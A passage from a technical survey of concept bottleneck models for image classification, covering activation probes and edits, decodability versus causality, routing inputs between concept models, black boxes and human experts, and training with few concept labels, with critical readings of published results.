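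The new networks can also learn from different data than the classifier did. Dominici and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured digits and AnyCBM on grey digits with concept labels. On coloured digits, the classifier's accuracy at predicting parity was 98.6% with or without AnyCBM, compared with 74.4% for a CBM trained on grey digits.

AnyCBM's concept accuracy on those coloured digits was only 90.9%. This figure probably counts each of the ten concept values separately, because the CBM's 88.7% would be hard to reconcile with its much lower accuracy on parity if whole digits were counted. On that reading, 90.9% is barely better than marking every concept as absent. Such poor concept predictions are unlikely to produce 98.6% accuracy on parity by themselves, so the concept scores probably leak other information about the image. Dominici and colleagues suggest that AnyCBM should also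 need fewer concept labels than a CBM, but they did not test this.

### A readable concept may be an unused one

A probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not whether the upper part of the classifier uses that information. An edit tests this only indirectly.

Suppose an x-ray classifier has two activations. The first, $z_1$, is high when there is fluid around the lungs. The second, $z_2$, is high when the image shows a chest drain, which many patients with this fluid have. The classifier ignores the fluid and uses only the drain:

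$$r(z) = \sigma(4 z_2 - 2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A linear probe for "fluid" might learn to weight both activations equally, because both predict the concept in its training data.

Now suppose the classifier misses a patient who has fluid but no drain. Both activations are 0, and the predicted probability is 12%. A doctor sets "fluid" to present. With a linear probe, the smallest edit by ordinary distance moves the activations in the direction of the probe's weights, so both rise together, say to 0.8. The probability rises to 77%. The edit has corrected the diagnosis, but the classifier still doesn't use fluid. Its prediction changed because the edit also made the activations indicate a drain that the patient doesn't have.

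If the probe had relied on $z_1$ alone, the same correction would have changed nothing. The result of an edit therefore depends on the probe as well as the classifier. It also depends on the distance measure. When Marcinkevičs and colleagues replaced ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activation vectors, corrections slightly lowered the untouched animal classifier's AUC instead of raising it.

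The animal and bird results raise a similar doubt. Since all grizzly bears have the same concept labels, a probe for "fierce" can learn to recognise the fierce species rather than fierceness itself. Correcting several concepts at once may then just push the activations towards "grizzly bear".

An unsuccessful edit is also inconclusive, because the classifier may use a different copy of the information from the one the probe found. This could have happened with the x-rays. A classifier that detects findings presumably responds to something related to pneumonia and fractures, yet corrections did not help it. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not rely strongly on these concepts. The probe's poor performance could also be the reason, as its average AUC on the concepts was 0.743.

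### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch between decodability and causality in one network. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten simple shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each. They trained probes to predict the total count from a single patch's activations, then copied a patch's activations from one image into another to see whether the network's answer changed.

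In the final layers, probes predicted the count from patches containing an object with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet copying a patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. The test covered one network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that this mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

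*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text. A probe with access to all the activations succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at one early layer. The probe's accuracy would not have helped a developer choose that layer to edit.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied an existing probe that could detect from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. They asked the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whether statements were true while instructing it to answer incorrectly. They split its activations into 16,384 recurring patterns, called features, and ranked these once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only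 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

When the researchers removed features that ranked highly for both the probe and the answer, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The first result is partly due to the selection method, because the researchers had chosen those features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank, with 12.2% of answers changing for the features important to both and 8.5% for those important mainly to the probe.

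Removing the features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its output by 24%, while removing the shared features shifted it by only 5%. This matters for activation editing because an edit could likewise bring a probe's output into line with a doctor's correction while barely affecting what the classifier uses.

In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (2021), Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues gave CME 500 labelled images and varied how much the task depended on each concept. The less the task depended on a concept, the less accurately CME predicted it. This suggests that with few labels, a concept that is easy to read may be more likely to matter, although the later tests show that this is not a reliable rule.

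### What a successful edit proves

If editing activations in an otherwise untouched classifier reliably changes its predictions, the classifier is sensitive to those activations. Attributing this sensitivity to the concept requires checking that the probe isn't relying on something that usually accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a way to check this by changing the relevant part of the input and seeing whether the same probe still works without retraining. The probe in the example would be tested on x-rays with fluid but no drain, and with a drain but no fluid.

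Researchers can also remove information instead of adding it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured the change in the model's performance. If removing the "fluid" direction doesn't change a classifier's performance, the classifier probably wasn't relying on it.

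The edited activations should also resemble ones the classifier produces naturally, because its response to activations it would never otherwise encounter is poor evidence of how it makes its usual predictions. On the artificial data, Marcinkevičs and colleagues found that edits with $\lambda = 0.2$ mostly stayed close to ordinary activations. Many fell outside the normal range at $\lambda = 0.4$, and the main experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$.

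After fine-tuning, a successful edit is even weaker evidence about the original classifier, because the upper part has been trained to respond to such edits. A doctor may still prefer the fine-tuned x-ray classifier, which makes better use of corrections and had a higher AUC before any were made. But its response to a corrected "pneumonia" concept can't explain the original classifier's earlier diagnoses.

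## Routing inputs to a concept model, a black box or a person

The Sidecar CBM uses a fixed threshold to decide which inputs get a concept explanation. Other designs learn this decision from data, or send uncertain inputs to a person instead of a black box. With a learned selector, concept models have handled at least 90% of the inputs on several datasets, with overall accuracy or AUC falling by 2 to 5 points. Asking people can work better, but only if they judge the concepts reliably.

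### Route, interpret, repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start with a trained black box and move its work to small concept models, one group of inputs at a time. They call the method "route, interpret and repeat". It reads concepts from the black box's activations, much as a probe does, and then trains three parts in each round:

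- The selector takes an input's concept scores and outputs the probability that a concept model should handle it.
- The expert is that concept model. It predicts the target from the concepts alone and gives a logical rule for its answer.
- The residual network handles the inputs that the selector rejects. It is a copy of the black box with its last few layers retrained for those inputs.

The residual network then becomes the black box for the next round, which adds another selector and expert. A new input goes to the first expert whose selector gives it a probability of at least 0.5. If no selector does, the last residual network classifies it and the user gets no explanation.

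As in the Sidecar CBM, each answer comes entirely from concepts or entirely from a black box. The experts learn mainly by imitating the black box, but they replace it on the inputs they accept, so they are not surrogate explainers.

Ghosh and colleagues use several experts because different photographs of the same species can show different features. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rule used a solid belly pattern, another rule used a multicoloured back, and a third used grey legs. A single concept model gave much the same rule for every photograph of the species.

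### Selective risk and the coverage target

A selector needs a reason to accept inputs that its expert handles well and to reject the others. Let $\ell_i$ be the expert's loss on input $i$, which is high when its answer differs from the black box's, and let $\pi(c_i)$ be the selector's probability for that input. For the first expert, the selective risk is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i\, \pi(c_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi(c_i)}$$

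The denominator is the coverage $\zeta$, so $R$ is the average loss on accepted inputs. Suppose four photographs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Accepting all four gives a risk of 0.65, accepting the first three gives 0.2, and accepting only the first gives 0.1. Without another condition, the selector with the lowest risk would accept only the first photograph for explanation and reject the other three.

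Ghosh and colleagues therefore minimise $R$ subject to $\zeta \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a coverage target. In practice they add a penalty to the loss, $\lambda_s \max(0,\, \tau - \zeta)^2$, which is zero once coverage reaches the target. With a target of 75%, the selector in the example would accept three photographs. The bird models had six experts, each with a target of 20%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs had three experts, with targets of 60%, 20% and 15%.

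For later experts, the numerator also multiplies each loss by the probability that all the earlier selectors rejected the input. The printed denominator lacks this factor, so a second selector could reach its 20% by accepting photographs that the first expert already handles, while adding almost nothing to the numerator. The reported total coverage is at least 90%, so either this did not happen much or the code calculates coverage differently from the formula.

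The rounds stop when the experts together cover at least 90% of the inputs, or when the last residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. The second rule keeps the next expert from learning from an inaccurate residual network.

### What the experts cost in accuracy

The table gives accuracy for the birds and AUC for the medical images. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts from concepts extracted from a trained network, and one version adds a residual correction to every prediction.

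| Model | Birds, ResNet | Birds, vision transformer | Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.65 | 0.86 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Experts only | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
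| Coverage of the experts | 90% | 95% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Experts and residual network | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The last row of the table gives the fairer comparison with the black box, and there the routed system is 2 to 5 points behind. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not hurt the black box's performance, but the experts' score covers only the images their selectors accepted, while the black box's score covers every image. The routed system is also slightly behind the post-hoc CBM with a residual on every dataset in the table except ISIC, but about nine in ten of the routed system's answers come from concepts alone.

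The residual network does much worse on what is left. Its accuracy on the ResNet birds follows from the table:

$$0.84 = 0.90 \times 0.86 + 0.10 \times a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.66$$

Rounding in the reported figures could move this estimate by about ten points either way, but it is clearly lower than the experts' 86%. The same calculation gives about 71% for the vision transformer. The original black box also did poorly on the images left to the residual networks, so these photographs were hard for any model. If the black box was also right on 66% of this last tenth of the images, it must have been right on about 90% of the rest, where the experts scored 86%. The experts would then be about four points behind the black box on the images they accepted, rather than the two points the table suggests.

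After the first round on the bird photographs, the expert and the residual network together classified about 92% correctly, and most of the correct answers came from the residual network. By the last round, most came from the experts. The later experts handled harder images, so correcting concepts on those images is a good use of a person's time. When the researchers corrected 20 concepts on the images sent to the last two experts, accuracy with the vision transformer rose from 91% to 96%.

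The rules can also reveal a shortcut. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually indicated the type of bird. The network was right on 96% of waterbirds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land. For one waterbird that it misclassified, the expert's rule included the concept "forest". The researchers then fine-tuned the network to ignore backgrounds and built new experts from it. The corrected network was 95.0% accurate on average, while the new experts and their residual network were 90.2% accurate, so the explanations again came with lower accuracy.

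### Coverage can hide the patients who matter

In *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023) applied the method to 220,763 chest x-rays and five diseases. For pneumonia, the black box had an AUC of 0.79 and a sequential CBM had 0.60. The experts reached 0.80 on the 97% of x-rays they covered, and 0.78 with the residual network included. For the other four diseases, the experts' AUC was 0.13 to 0.16 higher than the CBM's.

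Only about 750 of the 24,000 test x-rays showed pneumonia, and about as many showed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For either disease, a system could therefore cover 96% of the x-rays without explaining a single positive case. Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich had the opposite problem. Their early experts tended to cover all the patients with a disease without distinguishing between them, so they set a separate coverage target for each class.

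As printed, though, the formula multiplies the overall coverage target by the share of patients in the class. With a target of 60% and 3% of patients ill, the expert has to cover at least 58% of the healthy patients but only about 2% of the ill ones. Reporting coverage separately for ill and healthy patients would show whether the explanations cover the cases doctors most want to understand.

### A coverage target or a confidence threshold

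The developer can fix a threshold for how confident the model must be, then see how many inputs get an explanation. A coverage target instead fixes the number of explanations, but the developer doesn't know how good they will be until afterwards.

A trained selector could have made a large difference in the Sidecar experiment if missing labels had pushed the score for a clear truck down to 0.25, because it could learn to accept that score if the expert was usually right on such inputs. It could also learn that low scores for every finding are typical of a healthy patient, a case that the Sidecar switch always rejects. But if the concept model had learned nothing useful, the coverage target would still push the selector to accept a share of the inputs.

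The selector can also accept an input with wrong concepts, because it learns only where the expert's answer matches the black box's. On the odd-or-even task, a smudged seven that the concept model reads as a one would count as a success, since both digits are odd.

Even the target coverage is not guaranteed, because the training penalty uses the average of the selector's probabilities, while the finished system accepts only inputs with a probability of at least 0.5. A selector that gave every input 0.4 would meet a 40% target in training but accept nothing. The selectors did not behave like this on the test images, where coverage was high, but data from another hospital could still shift their probabilities across the cut-off.

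A threshold can instead guarantee a minimum accuracy. The conceptual safeguard of Joren and colleagues answers only when it predicts one of two classes with a probability above a chosen level, such as 90%. If the probabilities are calibrated, at least 90% of its answers at that threshold are right on average.

The guarantee depends entirely on calibration. Joren and colleagues calibrate the concept model and the target model separately, then combine them on two assumptions. The first, that the concepts are independent given the image, fails for digits. The second, that the image contains no information about the target beyond the concepts, fails whenever the concept list is too short. If either assumption is false, the combined answer can be miscalibrated even though both models are calibrated. It is safer to tune the threshold on separate data with known answers.

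### Asking a person to confirm a concept

When a conceptual safeguard abstains, it can ask a person whether a concept is present. One of the paper's examples is a skin lesion with a 62% probability of melanoma, too low for a required 90%. Two concepts with invented numbers show how the system chooses its question. The concept model gives "irregular blood vessels" a probability of 0.6 and "dots" a probability of 0.4. The target model gives these probabilities of melanoma:

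| Irregular vessels | Dots | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.97 |
| present | absent | 0.92 |
| absent | present | 0.29 |
| absent | absent | 0.04 |

Weighting the four rows by how likely they are gives 0.62. The system then estimates how far each possible question could move this number. For concept $k$ with probability $q_k$, the gain is

$$\text{Gain}(k) = q_k(1-q_k)\,\big(p_{k=1} - p_{k=0}\big)^2$$

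where $p_{k=1}$ and $p_{k=0}$ are the probabilities of melanoma if the concept turns out to be present or absent. For the vessels, these are 0.94 and 0.14, so the gain is $0.24 \times 0.80^2 = 0.154$. For the dots, they are 0.698 and 0.568, and the gain is only 0.004. The two concepts are equally uncertain, but the answer about the vessels matters far more for the diagnosis.

If a dermatologist confirms irregular vessels, the probability rises to 0.94 and the system answers "melanoma". If there are none, it falls to 0.14, which is still not certain enough, so the system asks about the dots. It answers "no melanoma" if they are absent and abstains if they are present. When many images are waiting, the system repeatedly picks the question with the highest gain until it reaches a set limit on human effort. Joren and colleagues also let each concept count by a different amount toward that limit,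 since a beginner can confirm a red wing but may not recognise the species.

They compared the safeguard with a small network that predicts the target directly and abstains at the same confidence levels. The table gives the share of images each system answered:

| Task and required confidence | Direct network | Safeguard, no help | Safeguard, 20% of concepts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers, 95% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
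| Flycatchers, 95% | 0% | 0% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma, 90% | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer, 80% | 86.6% | 36.6% | 85.4% |

On skin cancer, the direct network without help answered as many images as the safeguard did with help, but on melanoma it answered none. Every percentage for melanoma is a multiple of 1/70, so the test set probably had only 70 images, which makes the results less precise than they look. The rise from 14.3% to 72.9% would then be from 10 images to 51.

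### Using disagreement between models

A single concept model may be confidently wrong. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure uncertainty by training ten concept bottleneck models and checking whether they agree. All ten must come from the Rashomon set, the set of models whose loss is within a small margin of a good reference model's. They used a margin of 0.03, or roughly 1.5 percentage points each in concept and target accuracy. They also penalise the models for producing similar concept scores, so that the ten reach their answers in different ways.

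If the models disagree too much about the target, the system asks a person for a concept and gives more weight to the models that had predicted it well. With one confirmed concept, each model's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the correct value. Suppose six models answer "melanoma" and give irregular vessels a probability of 0.95, while four answer "no melanoma" and give 0.10. The first vote is 60% for melanoma. After a dermatologist confirms the vessels, it becomes

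$$\frac{6 \times 0.95}{6 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.10} = 93\%$$

which is enough for a threshold of 90%. Feng and colleagues tested this on one kind of skin lesion and on photographs of beavers. Their graphs show that the system answered more images, asked fewer questions and made fewer mistakes than a safeguard with a single CBM. It also did better than a set of CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two classes are a narrow test, but the second comparison suggests that the improvement came from different reasoning and not just from having more models.

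The models share most of their weights, so training ten of them on the animal photographs took 2.8 GiB of memory instead of 37, but it took 176 passes through the data instead of 34. The penalty that pushes the concept scores apart could have encouraged leakage, because adding other information about the image to the scores is an easy way to make them differ. On the animal photographs, however, two measures of leakage were slightly lower than in models trained without the penalty.

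The drawback is that users get several explanations for one answer. One model recognised beavers partly by their teeth and small size, while another relied mostly on what was missing, such as stripes and a desert. Each explanation covers only one model's vote, so no single explanation describes the combined decision.

### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Conceptual safeguards assume that people always judge concepts correctly. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption and train the model to predict when a person is more likely to be right than it is. Each concept has its own classifier, which outputs true, false or "defer". The target classifier can also defer, in which case the person gives the final answer.

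For each concept and for the target, a wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking costs an extra $\lambda$. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$ and the person's with probability $h$, asking pays when

$$h - \lambda > p$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a person who is right 80% of the time, the model should defer whenever it is less than 70% sure. To learn when to defer, it needs the person's answers on the training examples as well as the correct answers, which is a lot to require where concept labels are already scarce. Pugnana and colleagues can't minimise these costs directly, so they use a smoother loss and prove that its best solution is also best for the original problem. The proof requires each classifier to have its own parameters, and they train these on top of a frozen shared network.

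One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 broad concepts that cannot distinguish a deer from a cat. Real annotators provided the answers about the target, and the researchers simulated perfect answers about the concepts. When there was no penalty for asking people, the full model was 98.4% accurate and deferred to them for 18.4% of the final answers. Its accuracy was 91.9% if it could defer only on the target and 90.7% if it could defer only on concepts. A black box that could defer reached 94.7%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, asking was rarely worthwhile, and the black box was 87.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the full model. People can therefore make up for a short concept list, but the list limits the model again when the penalty for asking them is high.

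In the bird experiment, the simulated people made mistakes about concepts but always knew the species. Deferring to them on concepts therefore brought no advantage, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. When the penalty for deferring was low, the model was right about the species almost every time because it passed nearly every photograph to these people. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of photographs whose species the model named itself rose from 74.6% to 88.9%.

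One photograph of a sparrow shows how deferral can help. Grass is in front of the bird's underparts, and its back is mostly out of view. The model deferred to a person on five of the 112 concepts, including ones about these parts. The person got some of the five wrong, but using their answers led to the right species, while the model's own values led to the wrong one.

### One lesion, four ways to decide

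The lesion with a 62% probability of melanoma can go to a residual black box, a conceptual safeguard or a deferring CBM, or straight to a dermatologist. Suppose that the dermatologist correctly diagnoses 90% of such lesions, that $\lambda$ is 0.1, and that the safeguard requires 90% confidence and passes the lesion on when it abstains.

The deferring CBM asks about both concepts because its confidence in each is only 60%. If the answers are "no irregular vessels" and "dots present", it leaves the diagnosis to the dermatologist. Its own answer would then have a 71% chance of being right, which is less than the dermatologist's 90% minus the penalty for asking. The safeguard reaches the same decisions but skips the second question when the first answer is enough to decide.

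| Option | Concept questions | Right if concept answers are perfect | Right if they are 80% reliable | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual black box | 0 | depends on the network | depends on the network | none |
| Conceptual safeguard | 1.4 on average | 94% | 81% | concepts, unless it abstains |
| Deferring CBM | 2 | 94% | 81% | concepts, also for the decision to defer |
| Dermatologist's diagnosis | 0 | 90% | 90% | the dermatologist's own |

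The calculation assumes that mistakes about the two concepts are independent. Asking about concepts beats a direct diagnosis when the answers are perfect but does worse when they are 80% reliable, because both systems treat the person's answers as facts. After the dermatologist reports irregular vessels, the safeguard puts the chance of melanoma at 94%, when it is about 83%. The deferring CBM makes the same kind of mistake. It uses the person's reliability on each concept to decide whether to ask, but its target classifier was trained on true concepts and treats the answer as correct.

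The deferring CBM has an advantage when people are worse than the model at judging a concept. If the dermatologist were right about the vessels only 60% of the time, the deferring CBM would keep its own prediction, while the safeguard would still request the dermatologist's answer and treat it as correct.

The black box takes none of the dermatologist's time, and it would be the better choice for this lesion if it were right more than 81% of the time and nobody needed an explanation. On the bird data, the ResNet black box was right on only about 66% of the rejected inputs, although choosing among 200 species is much harder than choosing between two diagnoses. A clinic would have to measure the black box's accuracy on the lesions that the selectors reject, because its average accuracy on all lesions would overstate how well it does on these.

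## Keeping the bottleneck and training it on few concept labels

Sidecar and routing designs send some inputs past the concept model. The main alternative keeps every prediction inside the bottleneck and trains it with fewer concept labels. Some of these models come close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, in one case with only a tenth of the bird concepts. They give a concept explanation for every prediction, but their concept scores often seem to carry a lot of information besides the concepts.

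### Coop-CBM: a direct head for training only

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, describe Coop-CBM, which has the same three outputs as the Sidecar CBM: the concepts $f(x)$, the direct head's prediction $t(x)$ and the target model's prediction $g(f(x))$. But Coop-CBM uses the direct head only during training. Its loss is

$$\alpha\, L_C\big(f(x), c\big) + \beta\, L_Y\big(t(x), y\big) + L_Y\big(g(f(x)), y\big)$$

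and the finished model always answers with $g(f(x))$. The direct head trains the shared layers to pick up features that distinguish the classes, including features that no concept label describes. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou don't let it give the answer, because correcting a concept would then have no effect.

They tested the model on the CUB birds with fewer and fewer concepts. They started from all 312 concepts instead of the usual 112, so the 10% condition left about 31. The table gives the percentage of species that each model identified correctly:

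| Model | 10% of concepts | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 33.6 | 62.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Sequential CBM | 45.5 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Joint CBM | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Coop-CBM | 81.4 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 82.4 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Standard classifier | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

The orthogonal loss in the fifth row pulls together the internal representations of images that share a concept value and separates those of images that don't.

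This experiment shortened the concept list but kept every training photograph's labels for the remaining concepts. It didn't test how Coop-CBM would do if annotators had labelled all 312 concepts in only a tenth of the photographs, which is closer to the problem the Sidecar CBM was designed for.

With 31 concepts, Coop-CBM was within a point of the standard classifier, and the direct head's training signal added about six points over the joint CBM. Better concept prediction does not explain this result, because Coop-CBM got 92.5% of the concept values right, while the sequential CBM got 94.2% right but identified barely half as many species. The 312 concepts come from 28 attributes such as wing colour, so if each attribute had one value per bird, a model that marked every concept as absent would be right about 91% of the time, only slightly less often than Coop-CBM.

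The two models differ in that Coop-CBM's target losses also train $f$. The 36-point gap therefore most likely comes from leakage, with $f$ learning to put other information about the species into its concept scores. The orthogonal loss raised concept accuracy to 96.6%, so better concepts may explain part of that version's result.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested for leakage, but only with the full concept list. When they trained Coop-CBM with hard concept values, its accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.1%. They conclude that the model can learn good concepts without necessarily leaking. That is reasonable for 312 concepts, although even hard values can carry extra information when there are that many. The same test with 31 concepts would have been more informative, because the shorter list leaves out much more information that the scores could carry instead.

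Coop-CBM did not match the standard classifier's accuracy on every dataset. On a dataset of 50 animal species, with 10% of the concepts, it was 92.6% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the standard classifier and 42.4% for the independent CBM.

### Borrowing labels from similar images

The semi-supervised CBM of Hu and colleagues deals with the other kind of shortage, in which every image has a target label but few have concept labels. It gives the remaining images pseudo-labels, which are concept labels estimated from similar images.

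For each unlabelled image, the method finds the $k$ labelled images whose features are most similar, and averages their concept labels. Closer images count for more:

$$\hat c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c^{(j)}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1/d_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} 1/d_l}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to labelled image $j$. Suppose a photograph of a sparrow has three labelled neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If only the nearest and the farthest have brown wings, the pseudo-label for "brown wings" is 5/7, or about 0.71.

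A network trained on these pseudo-labels can still predict a concept from an irrelevant part of the image. Hu and colleagues therefore also estimate from the image itself whether each concept is present. They compare the concept's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network, with the image's features at every location to produce a heatmap of where the concept seems to be. If the heatmap's average is above a threshold, the concept counts as present. An alignment loss then penalises differences between this estimate and the neighbours' pseudo-label, which encourages the network to find brown wings in the image when similar birds have them.

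With one concept-labelled photograph per bird species, or 200 in all, the semi-supervised CBM predicted 88.99% of concept values and 66.72% of species correctly. A plain CBM trained on the neighbours' pseudo-labels got 83.11% of the concepts right but only 5.51% of the species. With five labelled photographs per species, the semi-supervised CBM reached 92.09% and 70.07%.

The bird test is easier than it sounds, though, because CUB's concept labels are the same for every photograph of a species. Every training photograph keeps its species label, so with one photograph per species that has concept labels, the missing ones could have been copied to the rest without any pseudo-labels.

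Skin lesions are a better test, because two lesions with the same diagnosis can have different concepts. With one labelled image for each of five diagnoses, the model correctly predicted 66.6% of concepts and 66.8% of diagnoses. With 17 per diagnosis, it reached 76.5% and 74.6%, close to the 77.2% and 75.9% reached by a concept embedding model trained on all the labels.

Hu and colleagues report that with 10% of the labels, target accuracy averaged 3.93% below the best fully supervised concept model across four datasets. The gap was much larger on birds, at 12 points (67.7% against 79.8%). Their main comparisons are with other concept models, so they don't show how much accuracy a direct path would add.

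In an experiment on images of white blood cells, the model could classify cells accurately even when it got many concepts wrong. With one labelled cell per class, the full method correctly predicted 91.5% of concepts and 99.1% of cell types. When the researchers removed the heatmap estimate, concept accuracy fell to 57.8%, but the model still identified 99.5% of the cells. The target model receives a vector for each concept rather than a single number, and these vectors evidently still contained enough information to identify the cells.

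### A version for medical images

Hu and colleagues find similar images with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, which may judge the similarity of ultrasound scans poorly. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with HyperCBM. After every pass through the training data, HyperCBM updates the features it uses to compare images, so they gradually adapt to the medical images.

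HyperCBM also uses hypergraphs, which are graphs where one edge can join more than two nodes. One hypergraph joins concepts with similar embeddings, so that evidence for one concept can influence the prediction of related concepts. Another joins similar locations within an image and combines their features. The method then uses the combined features to weight the labelled neighbours it has already chosen.

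The table compares HyperCBM with an ordinary network trained only on diagnoses. PAS stands for placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Random guessing would give a concept AUC of 50%.

| | Placenta scans (PAS) | Breast scans | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy, 10% of images concept-labelled | 76.9% | 65.5% | 74.0% |
| Diagnosis accuracy, 40% concept-labelled | 78.8% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
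| Diagnosis accuracy, ordinary network | 78.2% | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| Concept AUC, 10% concept-labelled | 64.4% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Concept AUC, 40% concept-labelled | 68.2% | 61.9% | 60.1% |

With 40% of the images labelled, HyperCBM diagnosed about as well as the ordinary network on both kinds of scan. With 10% labelled, it was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the model of Hu and colleagues on the scans and about equally accurate on the skin images. These differences are uncertain because the datasets are small. The breast test set has only about 50 scans, and HyperCBM's accuracy on it fell to 64.7% when Yang and colleagues raised the share of labelled scans from 40% to 80%.

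The low concept AUCs are a bigger worry. On skin images with 10% of the labels, concept AUC was 54.6%, so the model could hardly tell images with a concept from those without it, although it got 88.3% of concept values right. A dermatologist would learn little from such explanations. Even with all the labels, concept AUC was only 62.3% on the skin images and 71.5% on the placenta scans.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts by setting high concept scores to zero. When they zeroed every score above 0.1 on the placenta scans, diagnosis AUC fell from 86.7% to 70.2%. They take the fall as evidence that the classifier relies strongly on its concepts. But after this change every concept counts as absent in every scan, so a hard CBM would give every scan the same diagnosis and its AUC would be 50%. Since HyperCBM still reached 70.2%, its concept embeddings must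 have contained other information about the scans.

### Better-organised features

Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, try to make better use of scarce labels by changing how the network organises its features. An image network contains many filters, each responding to a visual pattern. Huang and colleagues argue that a concept prediction is more reliable when the filters it relies on form a coherent group than when they are mixed with filters for other concepts.

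They sort the filters into 16 groups according to how similarly they respond to images, and add this term to the loss of a standard CBM:

$$L_G = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{S_k^{\text{within}}}{S_k^{\text{between}}}$$

$S_k^{\text{within}}$ measures how similar the responses of the filters in group $k$ are to each other, and $S_k^{\text{between}}$ measures how similar they are to the responses of filters in other groups. The term rewards high similarity within groups and low similarity between them. It needs no concept labels, and the finished model, called the latent decoupled CBM, has the same architecture as an ordinary CBM.

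On the birds, the difference is large. The columns give the accuracy for species, with concept accuracy in brackets:

| Model | 100% of concept labels | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 65.3% (90.8%) | 24.1% (89.6%) | 10.4% (85.5%) |
| Concept embedding model | 68.8% (91.5%) | 60.7% (90.1%) | 59.4% (90.1%) |
| Latent decoupled CBM | 68.7% (90.6%) | 63.7% (88.5%) | 63.5% (88.3%) |

With 10% of the labels, the latent decoupled CBM kept 92% of its original accuracy, while the standard CBM kept 16%. Huang and colleagues point out that the models with the most coherent filter groups also kept the most accuracy. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because it rests on three models, one dataset and one training run per result.

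Concept accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. With 20% of the labels, the standard CBM predicted slightly more concept values correctly than the latent decoupled CBM, yet its species accuracy was almost 40 points lower. The new loss might have made the concept errors less harmful or helped species information leak into the scores. An experiment with hard concept values would help distinguish these explanations. The standard CBM's collapse could also depend on how the training handled missing labels, and the same doubt applies to the Sidecar experiment.

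### Changing the answer without changing the concepts

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, use concepts to improve accuracy and do not claim that their models are interpretable. In one of their hybrids, a connection skips the concept layer, and the final layer adds that connection's output to the concept information. A second hybrid concatenates the two instead. A third predicts different concepts at different depths of the network, then passes all the predictions and the last hidden layer's output to the final layer.

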